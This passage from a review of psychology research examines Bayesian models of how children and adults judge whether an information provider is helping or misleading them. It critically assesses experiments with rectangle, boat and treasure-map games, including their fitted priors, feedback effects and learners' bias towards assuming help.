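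Intent also predicts accuracy better than knowledge does. Suppose that half of all speakers know the names and, independently, half want to help. Helpers are then right 62.5% of the time and hinderers 12.5%, a ratio of five to one. Speakers who know the names are right 50% of the time and those who don't 25%, a ratio of two to one.

The prior on helpfulness has a mean, which is how often the learner expects a new person to help, and a strength, which works like the number of occasions the learner has already seen. With a mean of 0.6 and a strength of 1, a single clearly unhelpful act halves the expected helpfulness to 0.30. With a mean of 0.9 and a strength of 3, the same act lowers it only to about 0.68, and it falls below one half only after three such acts.

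Shafto and colleagues compared the model with four sets of findings about four-year-olds:

- The children preferred to ask people who had been accurate before.
- They trusted a familiar teacher until she made mistakes.
- They sided with a majority against a lone dissenter.
- When they heard that a puppet always lied, most looked under the cup that it did not point to.

With a prior mean of 0.6 for both helpfulness and knowledge, the model's predictions correlated with the children's choices at 0.82. Three-year-olds differed most in the last task, where they still trusted the puppet. The prior that best fit their choices had a mean of 0.9 for helpfulness and a strength of 3.

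These priors are less well supported than the correlation suggests. The modellers set the prior mean by hand, to 0.95 for the familiar teacher and 0.1 for the lying puppet. The model therefore shows what a child who accepted the warning should do next, but not why the child accepted it. For the three-year-olds, the modellers raised the prior's strength from 1 to 3 before fitting the mean, so the data did not determine the strength.

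The mild lean towards helpfulness in four-year-olds is also fragile, because it disappeared when the modellers fitted the accuracy findings and the majority findings separately. The best mean for helpfulness was 0.5 in both fits.

In a related 2012 analysis, Eaves and Shafto brought research on teaching and research on trust into one framework, in which teaching is the case where the learner assumes that the provider is knowledgeable and helpful. Looking back on this work in 2016, they reported that the full model, in which the learner reasons about both knowledge and helpfulness, fitted four-year-olds better than a model in which the learner reasons only about knowledge. The knowledge-only model fitted three-year-olds better. This is consistent with the high prior on helpfulness for three-year-olds, because a child who is sure that everyone is helpful only has to work out who is knowledgeable.

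Their 2016 paper extends the approach to 24 conditions from 11 studies, with participants aged eight months to adulthood. For each condition, they tried 4,000 random settings of the priors and kept the five that best reproduced the results. When they pooled the conditions, the expected helpfulness was close to 1 at 18 months and more neutral by five and a half years. The pooled priors on knowledge showed no clear change with age.

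The separate fits vary far more than this trend suggests. The paper lists one example setting for each of the 24 conditions, and in 15 of them the mean for helpfulness is below one half. In three it is below 0.1, meaning the learner expects almost everybody to hinder. Fitting a single experiment well evidently does little to constrain the prior on helpfulness.

For adults, Schulz and colleagues fitted prior means of 0.60 when participants got full feedback and 0.68 when the feedback was noisy. These numbers are on a different scale. They give the expected chance that each of a station's experts endorses the better policy, so 0.5 means the endorsements are uninformative. Still, participants on average started out expecting the stations to be somewhat useful.

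### Why one set of answers fits several learners

In the models of trust fitted to children's choices, α is always 1 or −1, so differences between children can appear only in the priors. If some children expected helpers to choose their words carelessly, which would mean a lower α, they would rely less on what they heard. The fitted priors would then make them look less convinced of people's good intentions.

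The same problem arises in the row of three cells. The four learners in this table have different beliefs, but all give length 2 a probability of 0.56 after "cell 2 inside". The other columns show the probability they give length 2 after "cell 1 inside", and after "cell 2 inside" when it follows three rounds in which the provider opened only cell 1 and the length turned out to be 3.

| Learner | "Cell 2 inside" | "Cell 1 inside" | "Cell 2 inside" after three bad rounds |
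|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 helper, 0.10 random, 0.10 hinderer, α = 1 or −1 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| Certain of a helper, α = 0.8 | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| 0.42 helper, 0.58 hinderer, α = 2 or −2 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| Certain of random clues, priors of 0.50, 0.28 and 0.22 for lengths 1, 2 and 3 | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.56 |

A higher α makes a helper's clue more informative, and a lower belief that the provider is a helper makes the clue less informative. A single guess reflects both, so a modeller can raise one and lower the other without changing the prediction. The third learner thinks the provider is probably a hinderer but still leans towards the helpful reading, because a helper with α = 2 chooses so carefully that even a 42% chance of a helper outweighs the chance of a hinderer. The last learner ignores the provider's aims and expects short blocks.

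If the experiment uses only the clue "cell 2 inside", testing more people will not distinguish these learners. A different clue would distinguish some of them but barely separate the first two. The bad rounds separate those two, because the first learner becomes suspicious, while the second is certain that the provider is helpful and so cannot.

*Identifiability of Bayesian models of perception* (Hahn, Wang and Wei, 2026) proves a similar result for judgements such as the angle of a tilted bar. In those models, the loss function describes how much errors of different sizes matter to the observer. When every trial has the same small amount of sensory noise, different combinations of prior and loss function explain the data equally well. Varying the noise between trials, for instance by showing the bar for longer or shorter times, usually distinguishes them. The proof doesn't cover inferences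 about other people's intentions, but the remedy is similar to adding the bad rounds in the three-cell game, because both change something that affects the competing explanations differently.

Experimenters can also measure each ingredient separately. Alister and colleagues suggest asking people for a guess before they see any clue. Experimenters could also ask at that point how likely the provider is to help, which would measure the prior on intent. The 2023 games don't provide this measure because participants were asked about the provider after seeing clues, which could already have changed their minds.

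To measure α, an experimenter could tell people that the provider is certainly a helper, find the α that best fits their guesses, and then use that α in rounds where the provider's aim is unknown. This works only if people believe what they are told, because the experimenter could otherwise mistake their doubt for a different α. For example, the first two learners in the table give the same answer to "cell 2 inside", though one has a 20% doubt that the provider is a helper and the other has no doubt and an α of 0.8.

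## Early experiments with teaching and misleading games

The first experiments on the model mostly avoided the problem of unknown aims by telling learners what the provider wanted. Shafto and colleagues used "teaching games", in which some people pick clues for a learner and others guess from clues. This let them test the provider's and learner's equations separately.

### How people pick clues to help

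Eighteen students played the provider in the rectangle game. For each of 30 rectangles, they clicked two points to help a learner, who was not actually there. Shafto and colleagues divided every rectangle into nine equal parts and compared how densely people marked the four corner parts and the other five. The corners' share of the density was 0.87, compared with 0.50 for random marking. Red marks, which went outside the rectangle, were concentrated near its edge. The nearest of three bands around the rectangle had a share of 0.97, compared with a third for random marking.

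People also picked informative examples when the concept had no sharp boundary. Twenty-eight students looked at 27 cards, each with a line between 8 and 22 mm long, and picked three to teach somebody what lengths to expect. Nearly half picked a short, a medium and a long line, which together show the typical length and the range. Three cards drawn at random would include one of each only about 18% of the time.

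Another 30 students taught cause and effect using diagrams of three made-up variables, in which arrows showed which variables tended to switch on others. They picked two switches to demonstrate to a learner who couldn't see the arrows. If either of two variables can switch on a third, the best demonstration is to switch on each cause in turn. If one variable switches on a second, which switches on the third, the best demonstration is to switch on the first and then the second. Across the six possible pairs of switches, the students' choices correlated with the model's predictions at 0.94 to 0.97 for the three kinds of diagram.

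A fixed habit of marking edges would not explain how people teach in every task. When people in an earlier study by Avrahami and colleagues taught categories of semicircles that were hard to tell apart by eye, they tended to choose examples well away from the boundary. Shafto and colleagues' model produced roughly the same pattern when they assumed that the learner sees the shapes imprecisely and so could mistake a borderline example for a member of the other category. In the rectangle game, the learner sees exactly where each mark is, so the edge is the best place for a mark.

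### How learners read clues from a teacher

All 73 students in the rectangle experiment finished by guessing rectangles. One group of 18 had already played the provider, and a second group of 26 had not. Both groups were told that a teacher had picked the marks, but a computer had generated them from a small set of patterns. The third group, of 29, picked their own two points and found out whether each was inside the rectangle.

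When both marks were green, the two groups who believed a teacher had chosen them drew rectangles with the marks near the corners, as the model predicts, but people who picked their own points did not. Only the first two groups treated red marks as a sign that the edge was close. This is some evidence against a general preference for small rectangles, because that preference should have led everyone to draw tightly.

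But the third group also saw different marks. People who choose where to click may spread their points out or aim for the middle of the board, which could change where the marks fall in the rectangles they draw. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of knowing why somebody chose the marks from the effect of the marks themselves.

The model's predictions were less accurate when one mark was green and the other red, as in 24 of the 36 trials. The model predicts that the green mark will again lie near a corner. Students who had first played the provider drew their rectangles that way, though the effect was only just significant on a one-tailed test. Students who had only heard about a teacher did the opposite, as did those who picked their own points.

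Shafto and colleagues suggest that working out what a teacher would do is demanding, and that people who have taught can instead remember which clues they used for which rectangles. If so, the learner's equation describes people with relevant practice better than people in general. But the 2024 experiments with practised deceivers showed that practice doesn't always help.

The rectangle results also fit strong sampling, which favours small rectangles, and Shafto and colleagues accept that the two-green-mark guesses are broadly consistent with it. Their experiment with the line cards separates strong from pedagogical sampling better. They showed 84 people three cards and asked how likely it was that lines of other lengths belonged to the same category. Some people saw sets that teachers had picked and others saw random sets. Within each group, the researchers told some people that a teacher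 had picked the cards and others that the cards were a random sample.

A teacher would show the extremes of a category, whereas three random cards will often miss them. People should therefore expect fewer longer or shorter lines beyond the ones shown if they think a teacher picked the cards, and they did generalise less widely when they believed this. People who knew they were seeing a teacher's cards generalised less widely, on average, than people who knew they were seeing random cards, even though the teachers' sets covered a wider range. Strong sampling cannot account for this, because both kinds of set came from the true category.

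This is the cleanest result in the paper, but it compares groups with one another, so it can't show whether people are partly biased towards assuming helpfulness. The groups would rank in the same order even if people who thought the cards were random still leaned slightly towards the interpretation that fits cards chosen by a teacher.

The causal experiment also gave every learner the same clues, in a booklet of ten scenarios. Some of the 86 students believed that a teacher had picked which variables to switch on, and the others believed that the person picking was trying to work out the causes. If one variable was switched on twice and the other two came on both times, the first may switch on both of the others directly, or it may switch on the second, which switches on the third. A teacher who had the chain in mind would have used one demonstration to show the second variable switching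 on the third, so the direct arrangement is more likely if a teacher picked the switches. Learners who believed that a teacher had picked them did prefer the direct arrangement.

The evidence is weaker than this summary suggests. Students who did not believe there was a teacher showed the same preference in one of the two ambiguous scenarios. The preference was clearly larger among people who had taught first than among these students, but only marginally larger among people who had merely heard about a teacher (p = 0.054). In two further scenarios, where a cause unexpectedly failed or an effect occurred by chance, only people who had taught first drew the predicted conclusion.

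### What learners gained from knowing the provider's aim

Warner and colleagues included providers who wanted the learner to fail, which none of these experiments did. In their game, a boat fills one, two or three of three windows, and the provider opens two of them. The learner then bets up to five points on whether boat or water is behind the third. In the first of two experiments, 64 students played in pairs for 48 rounds. Half the providers shared the learner's score and so wanted to help, while the other half scored only when the learner was wrong. The learners knew which kind of provider they had.

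Learners were right 87% of the time with helpers and 51% with hinderers. Most of this difference comes from the clues rather than from knowing the provider's aim. Some pair of windows reveals the answer when the boat is large or small, but no pair does when it is medium. For example, if the boat is in both end windows, it must also be in the middle. A good helper reveals the answer in four rounds out of six, and a hinderer can always avoid doing so.

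The table shows how often different learners would be right if helpers always revealed the answer when they could and hinderers never did. All these learners deduce the answer when logic alone determines it.

| What the learner does when logic leaves the answer open | With a helper | With a hinderer |
|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| Assumes a helper, so guesses that the boat is medium | 1.00 | 0.33 |
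| Assumes a hinderer, so never guesses that the boat is medium | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Actual learners | 0.87 | 0.51 |

Actual learners did about as well as someone who ignored the provider's aim and tossed a coin. With a hinderer, they could have been right two-thirds of the time by never guessing a medium boat, whichever windows the provider opened. In the model, one round of reasoning about a hinderer leads to the same guesses.

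However, Warner and colleagues converted the size of each bet into a probability, and cautious bets may have lowered the accuracy figures. If so, even an ideal learner who bet in proportion to those one-round probabilities would have scored only about 0.53 against a hinderer. The accuracy figures therefore don't show whether learners ignored the provider's aim or took it into account but bet cautiously.

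A more direct test uses only the six patterns of open windows that don't logically settle the answer. When boat was visible on the left and in the middle, the model predicts that learners will lean more towards water with a helper than with a hinderer. When boat was visible at one end and water at the other, it predicts that they will lean more towards boat with a helper. Learners' bets showed this reversal. However, the statistical test has 153 degrees of freedom for only 29 learners, so it apparently treated several answers from the same person as independent, which would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

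Learners could also see both scores in this experiment, and if the scores changed after every round, they could work out what had been behind the closed window. Helpers showed both ends of a large boat 98% of the time, so when a helper showed boat on the left and in the middle, there was nearly always water on the right. A learner could learn this by remembering earlier rounds, without considering the provider's aim. Learners with helpers improved on medium boats over the 48 rounds, and learners with hinderers did not.

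Helpers also became more predictable. With a medium boat there is no best pair of windows to open, but a learner can work out what a provider's choice means if the provider always makes the same one. In their first three games with medium boats, 3 of the 15 helpers made the same choice each time, and in their last three, 12 did. None of the 14 hinderers was consistent at first, and only one was at the end. The model's equations allow many such conventions, and helpers and their learners seem to have settled on one through repeated play, which the model leaves out.

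Warner and colleagues report high correlations between the model and players' choices: 0.93 for helpers, 0.98 for learners paired with helpers, 0.98 for hinderers, and 0.93 for learners paired with hinderers. The learners' correlations are less impressive than they look, because learners can work out the answer by logic alone in six of the twelve window patterns. Suppose a learner ignored the provider's aim, answered those six correctly, and gave boat a probability of 0.50 in the other six. That learner's answers would still correlate at about 0.98 with the model's one-round predictions for a helper and 0.99 with those for a hinderer.

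The providers' correlations are better evidence, because a provider can hide any of the three windows whatever the boat, and no choice is logically better than another. Hinderers hid one end of a large boat 99% of the time. Most of the predicted patterns were already visible in the first 12 rounds, before participants had much chance to learn from experience.

### Whether learners could tell who was helping

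In the second boat experiment, 92 students played the same game, but the researchers told learners to assume nothing about the provider's aim and hid the provider's score, which would have revealed that aim. Learners could apparently still see their own score. They were right 80% of the time with helpers and 46% with hinderers, which again is close to what they would get by using logic where it settled the answer and guessing otherwise. The predicted reversal on the unsettled patterns also appeared.

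These figures leave out 15 pairs, about a third of the sample. In most of them, the learner had made more than two errors on patterns that could be judged by logic alone. Warner and colleagues think that not knowing the provider's aim made the instructions harder to follow. The remaining 31 learners were those who reasoned most carefully, so the results may not hold for people in general.

At the end, learners rated the provider from −10 (extremely deceptive) to 10 (extremely helpful). Helpers averaged 3.94 and hinderers −2.47, so learners could tell them apart from the clues but judged the hinderers rather mildly. An ideal learner who found out the truth after each round would have been practically certain who was a hinderer. In 16 of the 48 rounds there was a small boat at one end, and the model's one-round predictions make a hinderer 2.5 times as likely as a helper to leave the third window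 in doubt in such a round. After 16 such clues, the odds favour a hinderer by more than two million to one. However, a rating reflects how deceptive the provider seems as well as how sure the learner is, and the hinderers had told no lies.

*To catch a liar* (Montague, Navarro and colleagues, 2011) used a rectangle game in which providers could lie. A gang has buried stolen money in rectangular plots, and the learner plays an investigator. The investigator has five turns for each of 20 plots, and on each turn can ask an informant for a hint or dig at a chosen point. Digging always reveals the truth. The 116 students played in pairs and did not see their scores. Informants were instructed either to help or to hinder, and investigators knew that both were possible.

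Hindering informants lied in 41% of their hints and helpful ones in 7%. With a negative α, the provider's equation would make hinderers lie every time, but they told the truth more often than not, probably because lies are easier to catch. They preferred true hints that were of little use, and 31% of their hints marked points well outside the rectangle, compared with 10% for helpers.

Investigators made larger errors with hinderers. The distances between the corners they drew and the true corners added up to an average of 825 pixels with hinderers and 594 with helpers. But they asked hinderers for only 17 hints and helpers for 23 in 100 turns, so most of what they knew came from digging.

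Investigators also seldom checked the hints they received. They dug at the hinted point for 29% of hints from hinderers and 28% of hints from helpers, and 19 of the 52 investigators in the analysis never checked a hint. This isn't necessarily careless, because asking for a hint and then checking it takes two turns to learn what a single dig would reveal. The only extra gain is knowledge about the informant, which is useful later, if at all.

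Even so, investigators could tell helpers from hinderers. They rated helpers 16.64 on average and hinderers 9.48, on a scale from 1 to 21 where 11 is neutral. Those who never checked a hint told the two apart about as well as those who did, perhaps because helpers mostly marked points inside the rectangle and hinderers mostly marked points far outside it. Among those who did check, the rating correlated at 0.79 with the share of hints confirmed as true minus the share exposed as lies.

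In both this game and the boat game, learners rated helpers further above neutral than they rated hinderers below it. On scales that run ten points either side of neutral, helpers scored 5.6 points above it in the game with informants and 3.9 above it in the boat game, while hinderers scored only 1.5 and 2.5 below it. Learners may have expected help from the start, as a Bayesian learner with a favourable prior would. They may also have been reluctant to call a fellow student deceptive, or have thought that a hinderer who tells the truth most of the time deserves a middling rating. Neither Montague and colleagues nor Warner and colleagues asked for a rating before the first hint, so the data don't distinguish these explanations.

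Learners in these games are also difficult to compare because their clues came from real partners, so learners with hinderers saw different clues from learners with helpers. Lower accuracy could come from worse reasoning or just from worse clues. Alister and colleagues later removed this difficulty by giving all learners the same target clues.

### When providers mislead and when they say little

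In theory, a provider who wants to conceal the truth without lying should be more willing to mislead a trusting learner than a suspicious one. Ransom and colleagues tested whether people follow this pattern.

In a preliminary study, 96 students chose what they would say in seven situations like that of the gambler back from Las Vegas. They chose the full truth 37% of the time, a misleading truth 37%, an uninformative remark 15% and a lie 10%. So students who wanted to conceal something usually did it with a misleading truth.

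In the game used in the main experiments, a pirate and an explorer see the same four treasure maps, but only the pirate knows which one is genuine. The pirate has to show the explorer one of three sets of dots, and every dot marks a place where treasure is buried. The helpful set fits only the genuine map. The uninformative set is scattered and fits all four. The misleading set closely resembles one of the false maps but also fits the genuine one, and in some rounds it rules out one or both of the other two maps.

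In the first experiment, 120 students played the pirate. They chose the misleading dots less often when these ruled out more maps, as the researchers' model predicts. To vary the explorer's suspicion, the researchers told students that between one and five of the six sailors who might have sent the hint were deceivers, and that the explorer knew how many. The number of deceivers did not significantly affect the students' choices.

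In a second experiment, the researchers told pirates what the explorer expected. They recruited 98 people online and analysed the 76 who had shown that they understood the game. Pirates chose the misleading dots much more often when the explorer expected the hint to come from a teammate rather than an opponent. Ransom later calculated that suspicion cut the rate of misleading, relative to being uninformative, to about a third (a 2.4- to 4.6-fold reduction, 95% interval). Pirates can therefore take the explorer's beliefs into account, but apparently only when told what those beliefs are.

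Even with a trusting explorer, most choices were uninformative. Ransom found that under the standard model the scattered dots are the best choice every time, whether or not the explorer is trusting. A trusting explorer who sees scattered dots still leans towards smaller maps, which makes them believe less in the genuine map without ruling out any false ones. So the model explains why pirates often gave little information, but it cannot explain why trust made them mislead more.

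Ransom's solution is that explorers use the dots themselves to judge how carefully somebody picked them. Dots that trace the outline of a map look deliberate, so a trusting explorer infers more from them than from scattered dots, which look careless. A Bayesian learner makes this joint inference about the provider and the facts when the provider's aim is unknown. As a result, the misleading dots are the provider's better choice when the explorer is trusting and the worse choice when the explorer is suspicious. This version fits well, but Ransom devised it after seeing the results and set the prior probability of a careful provider at two-thirds to match the mix of hints in the experiment, so it needs testing on new data.

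### The same hints from a teammate and from an opponent

In *Where the truth lies*, Navarro, Ransom and colleagues (2019) added an experiment with explorers, which Ransom also reports in full. Ninety-eight people recruited online saw the same sets of maps and dots twice. In one block they believed that the dots came from a teammate, and in the other that they came from an opponent who could not lie. Because everyone judged the same dots both times, differences between the blocks cannot come from the dots themselves.

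People's choices depended on who they were told had provided the dots. When the dots were misleading and supposedly came from a teammate, most people chose the lookalike map. When they supposedly came from an opponent, the rate of choosing the lookalike relative to the genuine map fell to about a fifth. It fell to about a third for the scattered dots, which rule out no maps. The lookalike was the smallest map in half of the sets, and people seem to have favoured it when they trusted the provider.

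Ransom compared these choices with several versions of the model. Strong sampling or a helper who reasons for one round best fitted choices about a teammate's dots, while weak sampling best fitted choices about an opponent's. Reading an opponent's dots literally is a sensible defence, because a careful enough opponent will reveal almost nothing beyond their literal meaning. But it also misses an opportunity, because an explorer who recognised that the dots were misleading could have rejected the lookalike map.

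The averages combine two kinds of people. Of the 98 explorers, 58 chose the lookalike in at least five of the six trials with misleading dots from a teammate, and they changed their approach when the dots came from an opponent. The other 40 read the dots literally whether they came from a teammate or an opponent. The pirates divided less clearly into 32 who often misled a trusting explorer and 44 who nearly always played safe. Navarro and colleagues made these divisions after looking at the answers, so the exact numbers mean little. But the explorers' choices fall into two clusters, and an average halfway between two predictions can come from two groups who each follow one of them.

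Explorers showed little sign of a helpful bias once they knew they faced an opponent. One likely reason is that they had all four maps in front of them and could see that the genuine map fitted the misleading dots as well as the lookalike did. In the rectangle game, learners get no list of possibilities, so those who see two green marks close together have to think of the large rectangles themselves.

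## The rectangle experiments with helpful, random and misleading providers

Alister and colleagues gave learners this harder task in both experiments of their 2023 paper, with 798 people in the first and 804 in the second. At two points in the game, every participant saw the same clues, so any difference between groups at those points must come from what people believed about the provider.

### Four providers and one set of clues

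In every cover story, the clues came from Ellie, a student in the research group. Participants in the helpful condition read that Ellie was on their team and would earn more the closer their guess came to the true rectangle. Participants in the random condition read that a computer had picked the cells at random and that Ellie had only labelled them.

In the other two stories, Ellie was not on the participant's team, could not lie, and would earn more the further the guess was from the truth. The misleading Ellie thought that participants did not know her goal, while the uninformative Ellie knew that they did. This distinction is subtle, and participants had to keep it in mind while drawing rectangles.

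Participants had to pass a quiz on the story before they could play, and a reminder of it stayed on the screen beside the board. Four more groups played with the same four kinds of provider but read no story, so they could judge the provider only by the clues. The eight groups had about 100 people each, assigned at random.

The game had eight blocks, each with a new hidden rectangle on the 10-by-10 board. In each block, participants got four clues, one at a time, and drew a rectangle after every clue. The program accepted only drawings that contained all the green marks and none of the red ones, so participants differed only in which of the rectangles that fit the clues they preferred.

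Everybody saw the same clues in blocks 2 and 8, which the researchers called the target blocks. The hidden rectangle had the same size and shape both times, but the researchers flipped and moved it so that people would not notice. In the other six blocks, the clues matched the provider. The helpful group, for example, saw clues the model had generated with α = 1. These blocks made the story believable for people who had been given one, and were the only evidence about who was choosing the clues for people who had not.

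Identical clues make the groups comparable, but they can't be typical of all four providers. People who had worked out from the earlier blocks how their provider behaved would then have seen two blocks that might not fit the pattern. This probably mattered most for people without a story, who had no other information about the provider.

The 2023 paper reports only the second target block, which came at the end. Alister and colleagues found much the same results in block 2, though they were noisier because people were still getting used to the task.

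### Tight rectangles for every provider

Participants in Experiment 1 never saw a true rectangle. The researchers gave them a score for how close their guesses were only after the fourth block and after the last, to motivate them without telling them anything about a particular guess.

In the last block, people in all eight groups drew fairly tight rectangles around the green marks. Those with a helpful provider drew slightly tighter ones than the rest, but the difference was much smaller than the model predicts. The researchers simulated 100 guesses by an ideal learner for each of the four kinds of provider, and participants' drawings looked much more alike across providers than the simulated ones did.

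The participants had passed the quiz, and most of those who had read a story could still pick out the right kind of provider when asked at the end of the game. The rectangles drawn by those who answered correctly showed the same pattern as the full group's, which suggests that the results didn't come from people skimming the stories and drawing whatever seemed obvious.

This check is the paper's best evidence that a learner can have the bias without being wrong about the provider. The question came right after the last block, so people who had drawn tight rectangles moments before described the provider as unhelpful, though perhaps without being sure.

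The paper compares the drawings in plots, without significance tests, so readers have to judge the size of the differences by eye. But Alister and colleagues registered their method and analyses in advance, which limited their freedom to choose an analysis that suited the result.

The researchers also considered whether the task was too open-ended. Only a few clues identify a rectangle well, but there are many ways to mislead somebody about it, so a learner who knows that the provider is hostile may still have no idea what the clues mean. Such a learner might draw tightly around the green marks for lack of a better strategy. The second experiment tested whether people would do better if they could see how the provider worked.

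### What changed when people saw the true rectangles

In Experiment 2, participants saw the true rectangle at the end of every odd-numbered block, so they had seen four sets of clues with their matching rectangles by the time they reached the last block. They never saw the true rectangle for a target block. None of the 804 participants had taken part in Experiment 1.

People with a helpful provider drew even tighter rectangles than the corresponding groups in Experiment 1, and everyone else drew wider ones. This was also true of the groups without a story. Four true rectangles were enough to teach people with no other information that some providers place their marks at the corners and others do not.

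The groups with random, misleading and uninformative providers still looked more alike than they should have. People had learned that the tightest rectangle was often wrong, but not that a misleading provider's clues suggest a large one.

Feedback may not explain all of the improvement. The researchers also removed the score in Experiment 2, and they recruited the two samples separately instead of randomly assigning people to get feedback or not. Seeing the true rectangles is a far likelier cause than removing the score, which gave people very little information. Comparisons between providers within Experiment 2 don't have this problem.

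### Estimating α from a drawing

The researchers summarised these results by finding the value of the helpfulness parameter α that best explained each drawing. This value estimates how helpful the learner assumed the provider was. A learner who expects a helpful provider should prefer small rectangles, so a small drawing is evidence for a positive α and a large one for a negative α.

The calculation uses Bayes' rule again, with the values of α as the hypotheses and the drawing as the evidence. Suppose somebody learns that cell 2 in the row of three is inside the block and guesses length 2. After one round of reasoning, an ideal learner gives length 2 a probability of 0.58 if the provider helps (α = 1), 0.50 if the provider picks at random (α = 0) and 0.46 if the provider hinders (α = −1). If a modeller treats the three kinds of provider as equally probable beforehand, the guess changes their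 probabilities to 0.38, 0.32 and 0.30, in that order. A guess of length 3 would change them to 0.29, 0.34 and 0.37.

One guess therefore gives very little information about one person. A drawing on the big board gives more, because there are hundreds of possible rectangles and the model's probabilities for them differ more, but it is still a single choice. Alister and colleagues calculated the probabilities for each participant's drawing after the fourth clue of the last block, then took the median over the group at each value of α.

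In Experiment 1, the results favoured positive values of α even for groups with a random or misleading provider. People in these groups drew the rectangles that a learner who assumed a helpful provider would draw. In Experiment 2, α was again positive for the helpful groups, but the estimates for the other groups centred on zero, which corresponds to clues picked at random.

The first of these results is less clear for the uninformative provider. In Experiment 1, both negative and positive values of α fitted that group's drawings reasonably well. Alister and colleagues attribute this to overlap between the model's predictions for helpful and uninformative providers, so the fit is not good evidence that people understood the provider. The misleading and random groups are clearer evidence of bias.

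An α of zero is also hard to interpret, because people could produce it for different reasons. Some may have treated the clues as random, while others may not have known what to make of them. When asked about their strategies, many people with random or unhelpful providers wrote that they had not known how to interpret the clues and had just guessed. Someone who picks blindly among the rectangles that fit the clues will produce the same drawings, on average, as an ideal learner who believes that the clues are random and guesses in proportion to its beliefs about which rectangle is correct.

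People who were trying to be safe could also end up with an estimated α near zero. Suppose there are green marks at row 4, column 4 and row 6, column 5, and all 480 rectangles containing them are equally probable. The smallest of these has six cells and the largest covers the whole board. The guess that gets the fewest cells wrong on average has 30 cells, running from row 3 to row 8 and from column 3 to column 7. A learner who wants to come close to the truth should therefore draw a medium-sized rectangle, which counts as evidence for an α near zero. Alister and colleagues' method instead assumes that people guess each rectangle with the probability they assign to it.

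So the result of Experiment 2 is weaker evidence of what people believed than the phrase "as if the clues were random" suggests, but it does show that feedback moved people away from interpreting the clues as helpful.

### How large the rectangles were

Alister and colleagues compared the sizes of the rectangles people drew after the third clue, when the model's predictions for the four providers differ most clearly. These sizes are more informative than a single estimate of α, because an intermediate average may hide one group that drew small rectangles and another that drew large ones.

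| Provider | What an ideal learner draws after the third clue | What participants drew |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | The smallest rectangles that fit | Mostly the smallest |
| Random | All rectangles that fit, equally often | More small ones than predicted, but fewer than with a helper |
| Misleading | Large rectangles | Mostly small ones, and few large ones |
| Uninformative | Some small and rather more large ones | Mostly small ones, and few large ones |

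The preference for small rectangles was weaker in Experiment 2 than in Experiment 1, but still present. People with a random provider drew small rectangles too often even after they had seen four true rectangles. This seems to conflict with these people's near-zero estimate of α, but the sizes come from drawings at the third clue and the estimates of α from drawings at the fourth. A group can also have a median near zero while a fair number of its members still draw tightly.

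If people treated clues as random, it would be unusual for many of them to draw small rectangles. For example, 480 rectangles contain the two green marks at row 4, column 4 and row 6, column 5, and only 19 of those have twelve cells or fewer. If a hundred people picked at random from the 480, about four would draw one of the 19.

Caution can partly explain how people responded to misleading providers, since a cautious learner avoids the largest rectangles. But it can't explain why people preferred small ones, because a cautious learner who thought the provider was misleading would draw a rectangle somewhat above the middle of the range.

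Alister and colleagues were surprised that people had so much trouble, because they think a simple rule would have worked. Under this rule, a learner would draw the smallest rectangle around the green marks for a helpful provider and the largest possible rectangle for an unhelpful one. The rule is reasonable for a misleading provider but too simple for an uninformative one, where the model sometimes favours a small rectangle.

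The researchers also point out that the game is abstract, and that people might handle unhelpful providers better in a task they know from everyday life. A used-car buyer, for example, presumably has some idea of what a seller would rather not mention. In the revised preprint of their 2026 article, Alister and colleagues added the words "in our task" to the sentence that reports a helpful bias, and they kept that wording in the published version.

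Participants also worked quickly, earning $1.50 for a session of five to ten minutes in which they read the instructions, took the quiz and made 32 drawings. Even if they had spent all ten minutes drawing, they would have had less than 20 seconds per rectangle. Working out what a hostile provider would do with a large rectangle takes some thought, and people working at that speed may have settled for the first shape that fitted. With only four clues per block, their drawings could also have depended a good deal on the sizes they expected before seeing any clue.

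### Who recognised the provider

At the end, the researchers asked people whether the clues had been chosen in a helpful, random, misleading or uninformative way. Because the difference between misleading and uninformative is subtle, Alister and colleagues counted either answer as correct for both unhelpful providers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers from the 2023 paper and the percentage expected from guessing.

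| Provider | Experiment 1, story | Experiment 1, no story | Experiment 2, story | Experiment 2, no story | Blind choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 82 | 46 | 94 | 76 | 25 |
| Random | 64 | 30 | 51 | 30 | 25 |
| Misleading | 83 | 5 | 81 | 3 | 50 |
| Uninformative | 89 | 47 | 82 | 47 | 50 |

Of the people who had read that Ellie wanted them to fail, between 81% and 89% called her unhelpful. This may not have been difficult, since the reminder was on the screen throughout the game. A participant could answer correctly by repeating the story, without noticing anything about the clues.

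People in the random groups had read that a computer picked the cells, but 36% of them in Experiment 1 and 49% in Experiment 2 gave some other answer. Some may have doubted the story, and others may have answered a slightly different question, about what the clues had been like to learn from. Either way, telling people that clues are random evidently does not make everyone think of them as random.

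Without a story, people could recognise only the helpful provider. In Experiment 1, 46% did so, nearly twice the rate expected from guessing. In Experiment 2, where people were shown the true rectangles, 76% did. Alister and colleagues write that this feedback did not markedly improve people's judgements of the provider. That is true of most of the table, but the rate for the helpful provider rose by 30 percentage points in groups of about 100, which is far more than chance would produce.

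Alister and colleagues believe theirs is the first study of sampling assumptions to find that people can work out how a provider picks clues without a cover story or any other prompt to think about where the clues came from. They suggest that the clues matched people's idea of what helpful clues look like. But if people already expect help, they will tend to answer "helpful" when the provider happens to be helpful, which makes them look better at recognising help than they are.

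The 47% for the uninformative provider is close to the 50% that blind choice would give, since two of the four answers counted as correct. The 30% for the random provider is also close to chance.

People did far worse than chance at identifying the misleading provider, which was the oddest result. Among participants who were given no story, 95% called this provider helpful or random in Experiment 1, and 97% did in Experiment 2. The Experiment 1 result is roughly what should happen, because a misleading provider's marks look like a helpful provider's until the learner sees the true rectangle.

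Participants in Experiment 2 saw four true rectangles, which should have been a strong hint. People without a story used the hint to some extent, drawing wider rectangles for the misleading provider than for the helpful one. Yet only 3% described the provider as misleading or uninformative. Most of the others probably chose "random", since that is a natural way to describe useless clues when nobody has mentioned an opponent. But the published table gives only the correct answers, so it doesn't show how many chose "random" and how many chose "helpful".

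In the abstract of the 2026 article, Alister and colleagues write that people "usually recognized unhelpful providers". The 2023 figures support this for people who had read a story. But averaged over the four groups with an unhelpful provider, with and without a story, only 56% of answers were correct in Experiment 1 and 53% in Experiment 2. Almost nobody who faced a misleading provider without a story recognised that the provider was misleading.

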